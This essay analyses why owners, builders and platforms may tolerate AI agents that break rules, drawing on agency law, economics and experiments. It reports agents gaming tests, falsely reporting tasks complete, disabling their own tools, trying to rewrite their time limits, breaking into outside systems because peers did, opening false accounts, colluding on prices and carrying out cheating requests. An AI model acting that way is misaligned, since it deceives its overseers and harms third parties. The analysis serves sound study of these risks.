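# Why builders, owners and platforms may tolerate misbehaviour by AI agents

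## Who is involved when an AI agent acts for a user?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or websites. An agent asked about a holiday books the flights and pays for them, whereas a chatbot only suggests an itinerary. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a better mobile phone contract. The agent gets a list of offers from a comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account.

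An AI agent acting for a user can break a law, a rule or an agreement, and this can harm people other than the user. Several parties could prevent it: the companies that build agents, the people and organisations that run them, and the online services that host agents or receive their visits. Whether they do may depend on their incentives. Economists and lawyers studied similar questions about human agents long before AI agents existed.

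OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), its tasks included buying groceries and booking flights and restaurants. Operator worked in a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. Agents of this type consist of a language model and the software around it, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding lets the model split a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information between steps, and use outside tools such as a search engine or a payment service.

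### One booking, from instruction to action

In an invented example, a woman wants a table for two on Saturday at a restaurant that is fully booked for weeks. The restaurant takes bookings only through a reservation site, whose terms allow one account per person and forbid automated checking for cancellations. She tells her agent to get her a table. She does not mention the terms, because she has never read them.

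She is the agent's owner, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and for whom it acts. (Legal texts often say operator, deployer, user or principal.) She has the first chance to prevent a breach. She could tell the agent to follow the site's rules, or require it to ask her before it confirms anything.

Her instruction goes to the language model, which plans to look for a table and, if there is none, to use several accounts at once to watch for cancellations and improve the odds. The model provider is the company that trained the model. That training affects how likely the model is to propose false accounts and whether it refuses when an owner asks for them.

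A second company, the agent developer, may have written the scaffolding, the software that turns the plan into clicks. The developer decides which tools the model can use, how often it can repeat a request and which actions need the owner's approval. It could stop the agent from opening new accounts, though some legitimate tasks require one. Both companies are builders, and the difference between them matters only when one could act and the other could not.

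The agent now registers five accounts under five invented names and reloads the booking page from each every few seconds. If it runs on a hosting company's computers, that company could slow the traffic or suspend the customer, provided it can tell what the traffic is for.

By Thursday four Saturday tables have come free. The agent reserves all four, keeps the one at eight o'clock and releases the other three on Saturday afternoon. The reservation site could have prevented this by requiring a verified phone number for each account or by limiting page requests. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, put great weight on this kind of control. They point out that no agent can buy anything unless the seller cooperates, and they expect the practices that already support more than $1 trillion of online retail in the United States to control agents' behaviour too. Their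 argument is strongest where an agent uses an API (application programming interface), a formal channel that a site opens to other programs on its own terms. It is weaker where an agent uses a browser, as Operator did, because the site may cooperate without knowing who it is dealing with, as when it accepts four bookings that appear to come from four customers.

The hosting company and the reservation site are both platforms, which include any service that distributes or hosts agents and any site on which agents act. A third party is anyone affected by an agent's action who neither built the agent nor runs it. Here that includes the restaurant, which has three tables to fill again at a few hours' notice, and a couple who had been checking the page by hand and would otherwise have got the table at eight. The site is also a third party, because the agent broke its rules.

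One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trained the model behind Operator and built the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the other extreme, in which a different party held almost every role. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model of the owner's choice to memory, tools and messaging services.

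| Role | What it controls | Who held it in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, and limits that come with the model | Anthropic for two agents; the maker of Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, for four |
| Agent developer | Tools, memory, scheduling | The OpenClaw project |
| Owner | Instructions, permissions, the power to revoke them | The person who set up each agent |
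| Hosting platform | The machine on which the agent runs | Fly.io, a cloud company |
| Site acted upon | Accounts, request limits, bans | Discord for chat, ProtonMail for email |

Owners can have less control over their agents than it appears. For example, OpenClaw keeps the owner's instructions in text files, which the agents in the experiment could edit.

### Two kinds of misaligned behaviour

An AI agent's behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what the agent's owner wants, or from the law, rules and interests of others that the agent ought to respect. The victim is the owner in the first case and other people in the second.

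Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a faulty program and judges the result by whether the program passes its automated tests. The agent instead rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. The company itself suffers, because its program is still broken and the test results are false. Researchers have known about this pattern for years. Gabriel and colleagues describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners, which scored more by repeatedly crashing into objects that carried points than by finishing the race. They also cite an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code that limited its working time.

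The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were general assistants with email accounts and broad access to a computer, and they failed their owners in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. One agent needed to delete a confidential email but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its own email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. Twenty researchers were trying to make these agents fail, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often. The equivalent in the restaurant errand would be an agent that reports a booking it never made, leaving the owner to find out on arrival.

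She has no such unpleasant surprise with the five false accounts, because she got the table she asked for. The accounts left other people worse off, but she may never find out unless somebody tells her.

An owner whose agent fakes its work has a reason to complain, supervise it more closely or pay for a better one. She may have no reason to intervene when it cheats on her behalf, although some owners would object on principle if they knew, and a site that detects the cheating could ban her.

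Both can have the same technical origin. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes how people setting goals for AI commonly leave out something they care about, and the system then often drives the missing item to an extreme value in pursuit of the rest. The designers of the boat-racing agent left out something they wanted themselves, while the woman who wanted dinner left out something that mattered mainly to the site, the restaurant and the other diners. Perfect intent alignment, in which an agent tries to do what its owner wants, would not fix the second omission. Some researchers therefore propose law-following AI, which would refuse to break a defined set of laws even when its owner would gain. Gabriel and colleagues similarly suggest, as a starting point, that no agent should do what would be illegal for its user to do. However, a booking site's terms are a private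 agreement, and breaking them is often not a crime.

### Externalities and the principal-agent problem

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner weighs fuel, wages and sales, but her accounts don't include the cost of the dirty washing.

Suppose the table in the booking example is worth $50 to the agent's owner, and the couple who would have had it also valued their evening at $50. Suppose too that the restaurant refills only one of the three tables that came back on Saturday afternoon and loses $60 on each of the other two. The owner is then $50 better off and other people are $170 worse off. The couple's loss equals the owner's gain because the table changed hands, but nobody gains the $120 that the restaurant loses. If the owner thought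 only of herself when deciding whether to let her agent open extra accounts, she would count only her $50 gain.

Delegating a task to an AI agent can increase the harm to other people. An agent might keep five booking accounts and reload them all night, which a person booking by hand would be unlikely to do. Kolt notes that legal writers have long recognised that someone who acts through human agents does more, which exposes the public to more risk, and that those agents may do things that person would not have done.

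In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests differ from hers and who knows more than she does about how the work is going. For example, an employer cannot be sure how good a candidate is before hiring him, and cannot easily tell how hard he works afterwards. The resulting losses, called agency costs, include the damage done when the agent departs from the principal's interests and what the principal spends on arranging and monitoring the work. The principal and agent settle the classic remedies between themselves: pay by results, inspection and the threat of dismissal.

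Kolt treats the alignment of AI agents as a problem of this type but doubts that the remedies will work on them, because software does not by default value money or fear punishment and can act too fast for a person to follow. That is a serious difficulty for owners. But the usual model includes only two parties, and success means that one serves the other well. By that standard, the agent with five accounts did well. Economists can add outsiders to the model, and some versions include several principals who want different things, but the basic relationship does not include the couple.

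### Why agency law has three parties

Agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, must also cover outsiders because agents spend much of their time dealing with them. Desai and Riedl count "three players": the principal, the agent and the third party. The principal and agent have duties to each other. An agent must be loyal and stay within his authority, which includes whatever he can reasonably infer from a loose instruction. For example, an assistant told only to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 one.

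The third party, by contrast, needs to know who is bound by the deal. Desai and Riedl imagine a regime in which principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest. Principals could more easily impose costs on others without paying for them. Sellers would learn that they could not rely on an agent's promises and would stop dealing with agents, so principals would eventually lose the benefit of using them. On this account, delegation depends partly on protecting third parties.

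Disclosure matters for the same reason. An agent who hides that he is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract and has to perform it, so he has good reason to disclose it. The reservation site saw five names and had no way of knowing that one woman was behind them all. It also couldn't hold the software to the contract, because on the prevailing American view a computer program is not a legal agent, only an instrument of the people who use it. Kolt describes this view along with the scholars who dispute it.

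When an AI agent misbehaves, the penalties that would discipline a human agent must therefore fall on a person or a company. A Canadian tribunal decided a small case of this kind in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that the airline did not want to honour. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to the promise.

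Desai and Riedl complain that legal writing about AI has neglected third parties, and they say Kolt's article, which they read before its final publication, concentrates on harm to principals. The criticism is fair about contracts, but Kolt is closer to their view on externalities than it suggests. He argues at some length that an agent loyal to a single user can harm everyone else, and he asks whose interests the agent should serve.

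A safeguard is any training, restriction, monitoring or approval step meant to prevent misaligned behaviour, and each one takes money or time or makes the agent less convenient to use. If the developer adds a check that a booking exists, the owner waits a few seconds longer but avoids a wasted evening. If the developer blocks duplicate accounts, the owner is less likely to get a table, and the benefit goes to the restaurant and to a couple she will never meet, none of whom is the developer's customer. For any safeguard that a builder, an owner or a platform might adopt, we can ask who bears the burden, who benefits, and whether they are the same party.

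## How does this differ from the problem of aligning a single model?

Alignment research usually addresses cases where people want an AI system to behave in a certain way but cannot reliably make it do so. A builder trains a model on examples, ratings or written principles, the model learns something slightly different from what the builder intended, and both builder and customer would welcome a better method. Preventing the five false accounts in the restaurant example requires no new method. The developer could limit the agent to one account per site with a few lines of code, but may have no reason to.

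Real cases are less clear. A limit on accounts is easy to write, but nobody can yet make an agent obey the law in general with a few lines of code. When an agent breaks a rule, its builder may have been unable to prevent it, unwilling to pay for prevention, or some of each, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

### The argument that a loyal agent may break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that builders could solve the technical problem and still produce agents that break the law. Their reasoning has four steps:

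1. An intent-aligned agent serves its owner, in that it tries to do what she wants.
2. Owners sometimes gain from breaking the law.
3. An AI agent lacks the fear of prison or disgrace, and the conscience, that can lead a human employee to refuse.
4. An agent that is loyal to its owner may therefore break the law for her.

O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". It will often obey the law, because a lawsuit or a scandal would hurt its owner. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully follows traffic laws. But it breaks the law when the expected gain to its owner exceeds the expected penalty.

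A law-following AI is as loyal as one that would break the law for its owner, except that it refuses to act illegally. The contrast comes from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about the law's material consequences. H.L.A. Hart described people who accept rules as a guide to their own conduct, which he called the internal point of view.

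Whether an intent-aligned agent would open the five accounts depends on what counts as its owner's intention. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. The woman in the example asked for a table and never read the site's terms. If her intention is her instruction, the agent opens the accounts, but if it is whatever she would endorse after reading the terms, the agent should ask her first because she might say no.

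O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an intent-aligned agent will act lawfully if its owner wants it to. In the two crimes they imagine in detail, the owners order the crime. A gang uses an agent to extort $90,000 in cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old, and an American president tells a team of military agents to kill an election rival. An owner who never thinks about the rules is a harder case, because her agent could plausibly count as loyal to her whether or not it broke them.

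Builders also cannot yet guarantee intent alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues say that current training methods frequently fail in leading models. They consider this the main reason to expect lawbreaking, ahead of any unwillingness to try. An owner who wants a lawful agent may therefore get an unlawful one. The henchman argument concerns the lawbreaking that would remain even if the training worked.

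It is hard to dispute that some owners gain from breaking the law, but people disagree about how many would want an agent to do it for them. O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept the common reply that most owners want lawful agents. They write that most people would prefer not to employ a henchman and would probably be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously harmed someone for their benefit, but that many ordinary people might not mind if an agent cut a few legal corners. From the owner's side, every built-in legal limit is "a tax on the principal's goals", and developers have less reason to add limits that make agents less useful to their customers. How many owners think this way is an empirical question that legal argument cannot settle.

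Owners can also have a selfish reason to want lawful agents. O'Keefe's earlier forum post *Law-Following AI 3* considers two companies that might agree to split the profits from an advanced AI system. Each acts only through its agents, so neither will sign unless the other can show that its agents will keep to the agreement. This extends Desai and Riedl's point that sellers would stop dealing with agents whose promises they could not rely on. The incentive works best when the other side can check what kind of agent it faces and refuse to deal with it. The reservation site in the example could do neither, because it appeared to be dealing with five ordinary customers, and the restaurant's other diners were not party to any agreement.

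The claim that an AI agent lacks an employee's fears is fairly well supported. Agency law assumes that human agents must themselves obey the law, so they cannot escape liability by saying they followed orders. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by having his medicine withheld, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden personally for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, he cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person, and where the state is immune from lawsuits he has nobody to sue.

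Unlike a human accomplice, a henchman would also have no selfish reason to testify against its owner in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. It might also hide a crime from her so that she could plausibly deny knowing about it.

In principle, lawmakers could try to deter agents by threatening them with penalties, such as being disabled. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises three doubts about this. Designers may not want to include penalties that would lose them business. If agents become more capable than people, disabling them may be impossible in practice. And nobody knows whether the threat would deter software whose motivations may be quite unlike a person's.

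Conscience is different, because a builder may be able to train a substitute for it. O'Keefe and colleagues say that an agent could behave like someone who takes the internal point of view, whether or not it has a mind, and they note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. So if an agent lacks this restraint, its builder either left it out or tried to train it and failed. The third step of the argument is therefore as much about builders as about software.

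An agent can be fully loyal to its owner and still break the law. This does not mean that AI agents will increase the total amount of lawbreaking, and O'Keefe and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. The danger is greatest where the owner has few scruples and the victim or the police are unlikely to find out.

### Could an agent follow the law?

The proposal for law-following AI is narrower than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for a broad set of duties, but they put core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law on civil wrongs) well ahead of more specialised rules, and they might let an agent take some legal risks. They think the case is strongest where agents do the work of government officials, and they are unsure when the law should require such a design elsewhere. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical analysis of the proposal, describes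 it more broadly, as a general obligation on advanced agents to comply with the law.

They prefer law to a company's own idea of good values because democratic institutions made the law. Their example of a company relying on its own values is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused some requests for pictures of white couples. Many people concluded that Google had built its employees' politics into the product.

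An immediate difficulty is that the law addresses persons. O'Keefe (2025) admits in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to. The article proposes giving agents legal duties but not rights. It also suggests a way to handle offences that depend on a state of mind. For example, a person commits a deceptive business practice only if she knows that her statement is false or is reckless about whether it is, and a court may be unable to determine what an AI knows. But an agent that never makes a false or misleading statement when trying to obtain someone's property will comply with the rule, whatever it knows.

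Other critics doubt that anyone can build such an agent. One reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first post in the forum series that led to the article, argued that this must be harder than the unsolved problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off, since a law could require an AI to allow that. This argument counts against guaranteeing that an agent will obey every law, but much less against training an agent to refuse most requests for fraud. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds that AI systems' legal reasoning has improved but remains limited, especially if they are to comply with a law's purpose as well as its wording.

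Perfect obedience to the law may also be undesirable. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that AI could make absolute compliance feasible even though it would be bad for society. The reader of the forum post added that legislators wrote today's laws with today's technology in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer much of this objection by limiting which laws apply, though every law they exclude leaves some victims unprotected.

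A simpler policy would be to enforce the law against the agents' owners instead of regulating the agents themselves, perhaps with police and courts that also use AI. This would work well against crimes that are discovered. But an agent trying to keep its owner out of trouble can either obey the law or hide the violation, while an agent that treats obeying the law as a goal in itself gains nothing by hiding violations.

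### Alignment with an operator and with society

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, credits Korinek and Balwit (2022) with a broader distinction, between alignment with an operator and alignment with society. An agent aligned with its operator pursues its owner's goals, while one aligned with society also weighs the interests of the people it affects.

The agent with five accounts is aligned with its operator but not with society. An agent that got her a table by joining the restaurant's waiting list would be aligned with both. An agent that reserved a table but failed to tell her would be aligned with neither, because she would miss her dinner and the restaurant would hold a table that nobody used.

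The law only partly represents society's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal, and often should be. If the site allowed a customer to hold four tables and cancel three on the day, a law-following agent could still cost the restaurant $120, as in the earlier calculation. An agent aligned with society would take that loss into account, but its owner would be paying for a service that sometimes put a stranger's interests ahead of hers. Owners have a reason to buy alignment with themselves, and builders can charge for it, but alignment with society needs either buyers with other motives or a law requiring it.

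### When misbehaviour costs the owner

If the agent instead cheats its owner, she wants the behaviour to stop. Since every owner would want the same, one might expect the market to stop it. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tests this idea in a mathematical model published in November 2026.

Each firm in the model hands a fixed amount of computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent can use it for the firm's work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without writing software that works. The owner knows that the agent has this tendency but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses the amount to divert, b, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

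m(X)·Π(A − b) + f(b)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The AI capacity that the firm has installed |
| b | The part of it that the agent diverts |
| A − b | The part left for useful work |
| Π | The firm's profit from useful work, which also depends on wages and on the price of its product |
| f(b) | The "proxy score", or what the agent's objective credits it with for the unauthorised task |
| X | Total diversion by the agents of all firms |
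| m(X) | The share of its profit that a firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms |

The agent's objective therefore includes both real profit and a score that is worthless to the owner. The score is f(b) = ψ·log(1 + b/b₀), where b is the amount of capacity the agent diverts, ψ sets the score's weight, and b₀ sets how quickly the gain from each further unit of diversion shrinks. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would take from expected profit.

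Diversion always lowers Π, so the model covers an agent that fakes its work but not one that breaks rules to its owner's advantage, which would raise Π.

**How prices restrain diversion.** If all agents divert more, the amount of useful AI work falls. Firms then have less of it to combine with their employees' labour, so they want fewer workers. The number of workers in the model is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Each agent's objective includes profit, so this gives it a reason to divert less.

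The values in Pinter's first illustration imply that if useful AI capacity halves in every firm, output falls by about 13%, while the profit from one more unit of useful AI work rises by about 74%. Scarcity within each firm would raise that profit by about 59% even if wages didn't change, and the fall in wages accounts for the rest. Most of the restraint in this example therefore comes from ordinary diminishing returns. Workers and owners are both poorer than they would be without the diversion.

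**How shared risk weakens the restraint.** Diversion can also damage other firms. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In the model, total diversion determines the probability q of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income:

q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX)

m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρ·q(X)

Here ξ (xi) sets how fast the danger grows with diversion, and ρ (rho) is the share of income that survives a disaster. If a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would halve everyone's income, firms can expect to keep 90% of their profit.

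In the agent's sum, m(X) multiplies profit but not the proxy score. A coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. So as diversion spreads and the danger grows, useful work becomes less attractive relative to the score, and agents divert even more. Pinter notes that this feedback disappears if a disaster reduces the score in the same proportion as profit.

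Because of this feedback, the same economy can have more than one possible outcome. In an example where a disaster destroys 99% of income, total diversion can settle at about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. At 3%, the formulas imply a disaster risk of about 14%, and firms expect to keep 86% of their profit. At 87%, disaster is almost certain and firms expect to keep about 2%, so an agent has little to gain from useful work. Small errors in agents' expectations tend to shrink near the low and high outcomes and grow near the middle one. If the risk did not depend on diversion, only one outcome would be possible.

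When Pinter lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install, they can install too much. Each owner foresees what her own agent will divert but treats wages and the risk of disaster as given, because one small firm cannot change either. But when all firms expand together, they compete for the same workers and push wages up. This makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. The extra diversion raises the risk of disaster for everyone, and the higher risk leads agents to divert even more.

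In Pinter's numerical example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, but human welfare would be highest at about 0.86 units per firm. Every owner wants honest work from her agent, but owners still overinvest because part of the harm from each agent's dishonesty falls on other firms. The result holds only if some diversion occurs and the feedback is moderate, meaning that one more unit of expected diversion leads to less than one further unit of diversion.

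It can also reverse in an economy with two sectors. Suppose device makers install more AI and produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software firms' agents then have more to gain from useful work. In 25 of the 27 versions Pinter calculated, a small expansion in the sector corresponding to the device makers raised welfare, and in 14 of them it reduced total diversion. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one sector and do harm in another.

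**More checking alone may not help.** Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for faulty code. Verification reduces ψ, the weight of the proxy score, and its cost rises with its intensity. It does reduce diversion if capacity stays the same.

Yet owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. An owner who decides to check more assumes that wages will stay the same. When every firm checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gets a smaller return than it expected and agents have less reason to do useful work. Without shared risk, a small cut in checking by all firms would raise welfare. When firms share the risk of a disaster, checking also makes one less likely, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. In the model, welfare does rise if firms move a little money from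 new AI capacity to verification, which reduces diversion and leaves useful output about the same.

These results are theoretical, and their size depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Pinter obtained rough values by prompting four AI models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, three times each to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly risk of a common disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

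The low diversion is mostly an input, because the AI models were in effect asked how much agents would divert without shared risk. Some of their pessimistic scenarios are very different, and two of the 36 imply disaster risks of about 68% and 83%. The answers are opinions from systems of the same kind as those being assessed. As a next step, Pinter proposes estimating the model from data on real agents.

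### When each agent is aligned but the group does harm

Großmann argues that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned can form a harmful group. In a variation on the booking example, suppose the reservation site now allows automated checking, once a minute for each account. If 6,000 people have agents looking for a Saturday table, the site receives 100 requests a second. The agents take every cancelled table within moments, and someone checking by hand has almost no chance. Yet every agent is loyal and obeys the rules. An owner who told hers to check less often would lose her chance of a table and barely reduce the traffic.

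If "aligned" means aligned with an operator, the claim is therefore plainly true, and it follows from the idea of an externality. The claim is harder to establish for agents aligned with society, since such an agent would give some weight to the crowding it helped cause. But its builder would still have to foresee how thousands of other agents would behave. Großmann also describes a broader definition that counts any behaviour with harmful collective effects as misaligned, under which the claim could never be true. He recommends judging alignment against a target fixed in advance.

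The claim that individually aligned agents can form a misaligned group rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. Großmann opens with the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This suggests that agents can lead one another into misconduct. But the attack is not an example of aligned agents forming a misaligned group, because these agents went on with something they had identified as unintended and so were not individually aligned.

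According to Großmann, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that organisations made up of several agents can achieve their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives a possible example from finance, forecasting that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get round safeguards against market manipulation that regulators designed for people and firms.

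In an extension of Pinter's model, putting the agents of more firms under a single AI controller can reduce diversion or increase it, depending on which of two effects is larger. The controller bears more of the harm that its agents do to one another, so it takes more account of the shared risk, which reduces diversion. But it is also large enough to affect wages, and diversion becomes more attractive because it lowers the firms' wage bill.

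## When does an owner gain from an agent that breaks rules?

Suppose an agent breaks a rule and its owner gains an amount g. With probability p, someone traces the breach to her and makes her pay an amount D. If she thinks only of money and is indifferent to risk, she does best to let the agent carry on whenever

g > p·D

The probability p is usually the product of several others. Suppose half of the victims notice what happened, a fifth of those can find out whose agent did it, and half of those get compensated. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If the breach gains the owner $40 and costs other people $100, and she pays the full $100 when they claim successfully, her expected cost is $5. She therefore gains $35 on average by tolerating the breach. Society loses $60, because other people lose $100 and she gains only $40. Compensation does not change that total, since it only moves money from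 her to them.

With these figures, the owner would tolerate any breach that gains her more than $5, although society is worse off whenever her gain is below $100. She would stop tolerating the breach that gains her $40 only if victims recovered their money more than 40% of the time or the payment exceeded $800, and a payment that large wouldn't deter an owner who doesn't have $800.

An owner's gain from a breach includes whatever she would give up by preventing it. Even if she has no use for the breach, she may let it happen if reading through her agent's plans would take an hour that she values at $20 and her expected payment for the breach is $5.

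### Reputation, conscience and fear of the agent

Most people care about more than the money. A fuller version of the condition is

g > p·D + r·L + m + q·K

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r·L | The chance that customers, colleagues or friends find out, times what their lower opinion costs her |
| m | The price she puts on having done wrong |
| q·K | The chance that an agent that breaks rules for her will also harm her, times the loss |

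In the $40 example, these terms must add up to more than $35 to reverse the result.

Reputation matters most to owners with a good name to lose. If a hotel chain runs the agent, faces a 5% chance of exposure and would lose $800 in bookings, its expected cost rises by $40 and it should stop the agent. A private person whose friends wouldn't mind has no such reason to stop it. Repetition weakens the effect, because a firm can lose its good name only once. If the chain's agent commits 50 such breaches, the gains come to $2,000. The expected payments are $250 and the expected loss of bookings is about $740, assuming that the chances of exposure are independent, so the chain would accept 50 breaches even though it would refuse one.

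The result can also reverse if the owner fears her own agent. The same technical cause can lead an agent to cheat other people and to cheat its owner, so an owner who sees it do the first has reason to trust it less. A 2% risk of losing $2,000 would be enough to make her stop it. But she can also reduce that risk by keeping her bank details and private files out of the agent's reach, which protects only her.

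Conscience is harder to quantify, and delegation may weaken it. An owner who would never open five false accounts herself might not mind much if her agent opened them.

### Does delegation weaken conscience?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people could lie for money. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. Honest reports paid 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time paid 60. The game had no fine for lying, so under the owner's condition a participant only had to weigh a gain of up to 25 cents against her conscience.

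Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how they gave it instructions.

| Method of reporting | How a participant could cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report a false number | About 95% |
| If–then rules | Tell the program which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Choose a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
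| A goal on a dial | Turn the dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The figures were almost the same in a study of 597 Americans, most of whom had to delegate, and in a second study of 801 who could choose whether to. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit participants had to be, since someone writing rules must state the lie, while someone turning a dial can leave the method to the machine. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95% to 75%, because writing a false rule is about as explicit as telling a lie.

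The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. Only people who left the dial at the honest end of its seven settings counted as honest, so those who moved it a single notch did not. The main results still held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

About half of the participants delegated whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when they could avoid spelling out the lie. In a separate study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

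Owners of today's agents mostly give instructions in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die game, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with if–then rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%, while many of the human agents reported honestly even though disobeying lost them money.

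In another version of the experiment, cheating hurt a victim that participants cared about. They earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which carried a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out between about 25% and 40% across the two games.

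All four models are now obsolete, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues also reduced cheating by adding warnings, but an owner who wants her agent to cheat has no reason to add one. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the owner's instructions.

The experiments support the idea that conscience restrains people less when they can set a goal and leave the method to a machine. How far this applies to real owners is uncertain, because the stakes were a few cents and most participants (74% in both of the later games) said they would rather do the task themselves next time. An instruction such as "get me a table" uses ordinary language, but it leaves the method as open as the dial did.

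### How an owner can gain without asking or knowing

An owner may feel no guilt if she never learns what her agent does. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that prompted drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares, and a rental pricing algorithm that unlawfully fixed prices. The seller of the rental algorithm advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A landlord who read the advertisement would have known that the algorithm was meant to raise rents, but not necessarily that it did so through price fixing.

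Pricing agents could arrive at high prices without anyone ordering them to. In an invented example, two petrol stations on the same road each tell an agent to maximise profit, and each agent can see the other station's price. Each station earns $100 a day if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns $150 a day until the other matches it, and then both stay at the low price.

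Suppose the rival takes one day to match a price cut. Over a week, a station that cuts its price earns $150 + 6 × $60 = $510, compared with $700 if it leaves the price alone. An agent that learns from these results will keep the price high, and so will the rival's agent. Drivers pay more, and each owner sees only her good profits.

This result depends on the rival responding quickly. If the rival took four days to match the cut, the price-cutter would earn $780 in the week and the high price would probably collapse. Software that checks prices constantly can therefore keep them high where slower human managers might not. It is also harder to say who broke which rule, because competition law in many countries focuses on agreements between sellers, and here neither the owners nor their agents agreed on anything.

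An owner in this position has little reason to check how her agent sets prices. If she finds nothing wrong, she has wasted her time, and if she finds a problem, she must either give up the profit or knowingly keep it.

She may also hope to blame the software if customers complain. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system in 2017, when its fares rose sharply after the bankruptcy of Air Berlin, its largest competitor on German domestic routes. The public remained angry, and the president of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

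Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, studied how people assign blame when a decision can be delegated to a person or an algorithm. Their 149 participants, at a German university in 2019, solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. For some the delegate was another person, and for others an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. Each participant then said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to €4, for each combination of choice and result.

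| Who gave the wrong answer | Average reward when the possible delegate was a person | Average reward when it was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| The delegate | €0.83 | €1.30 |

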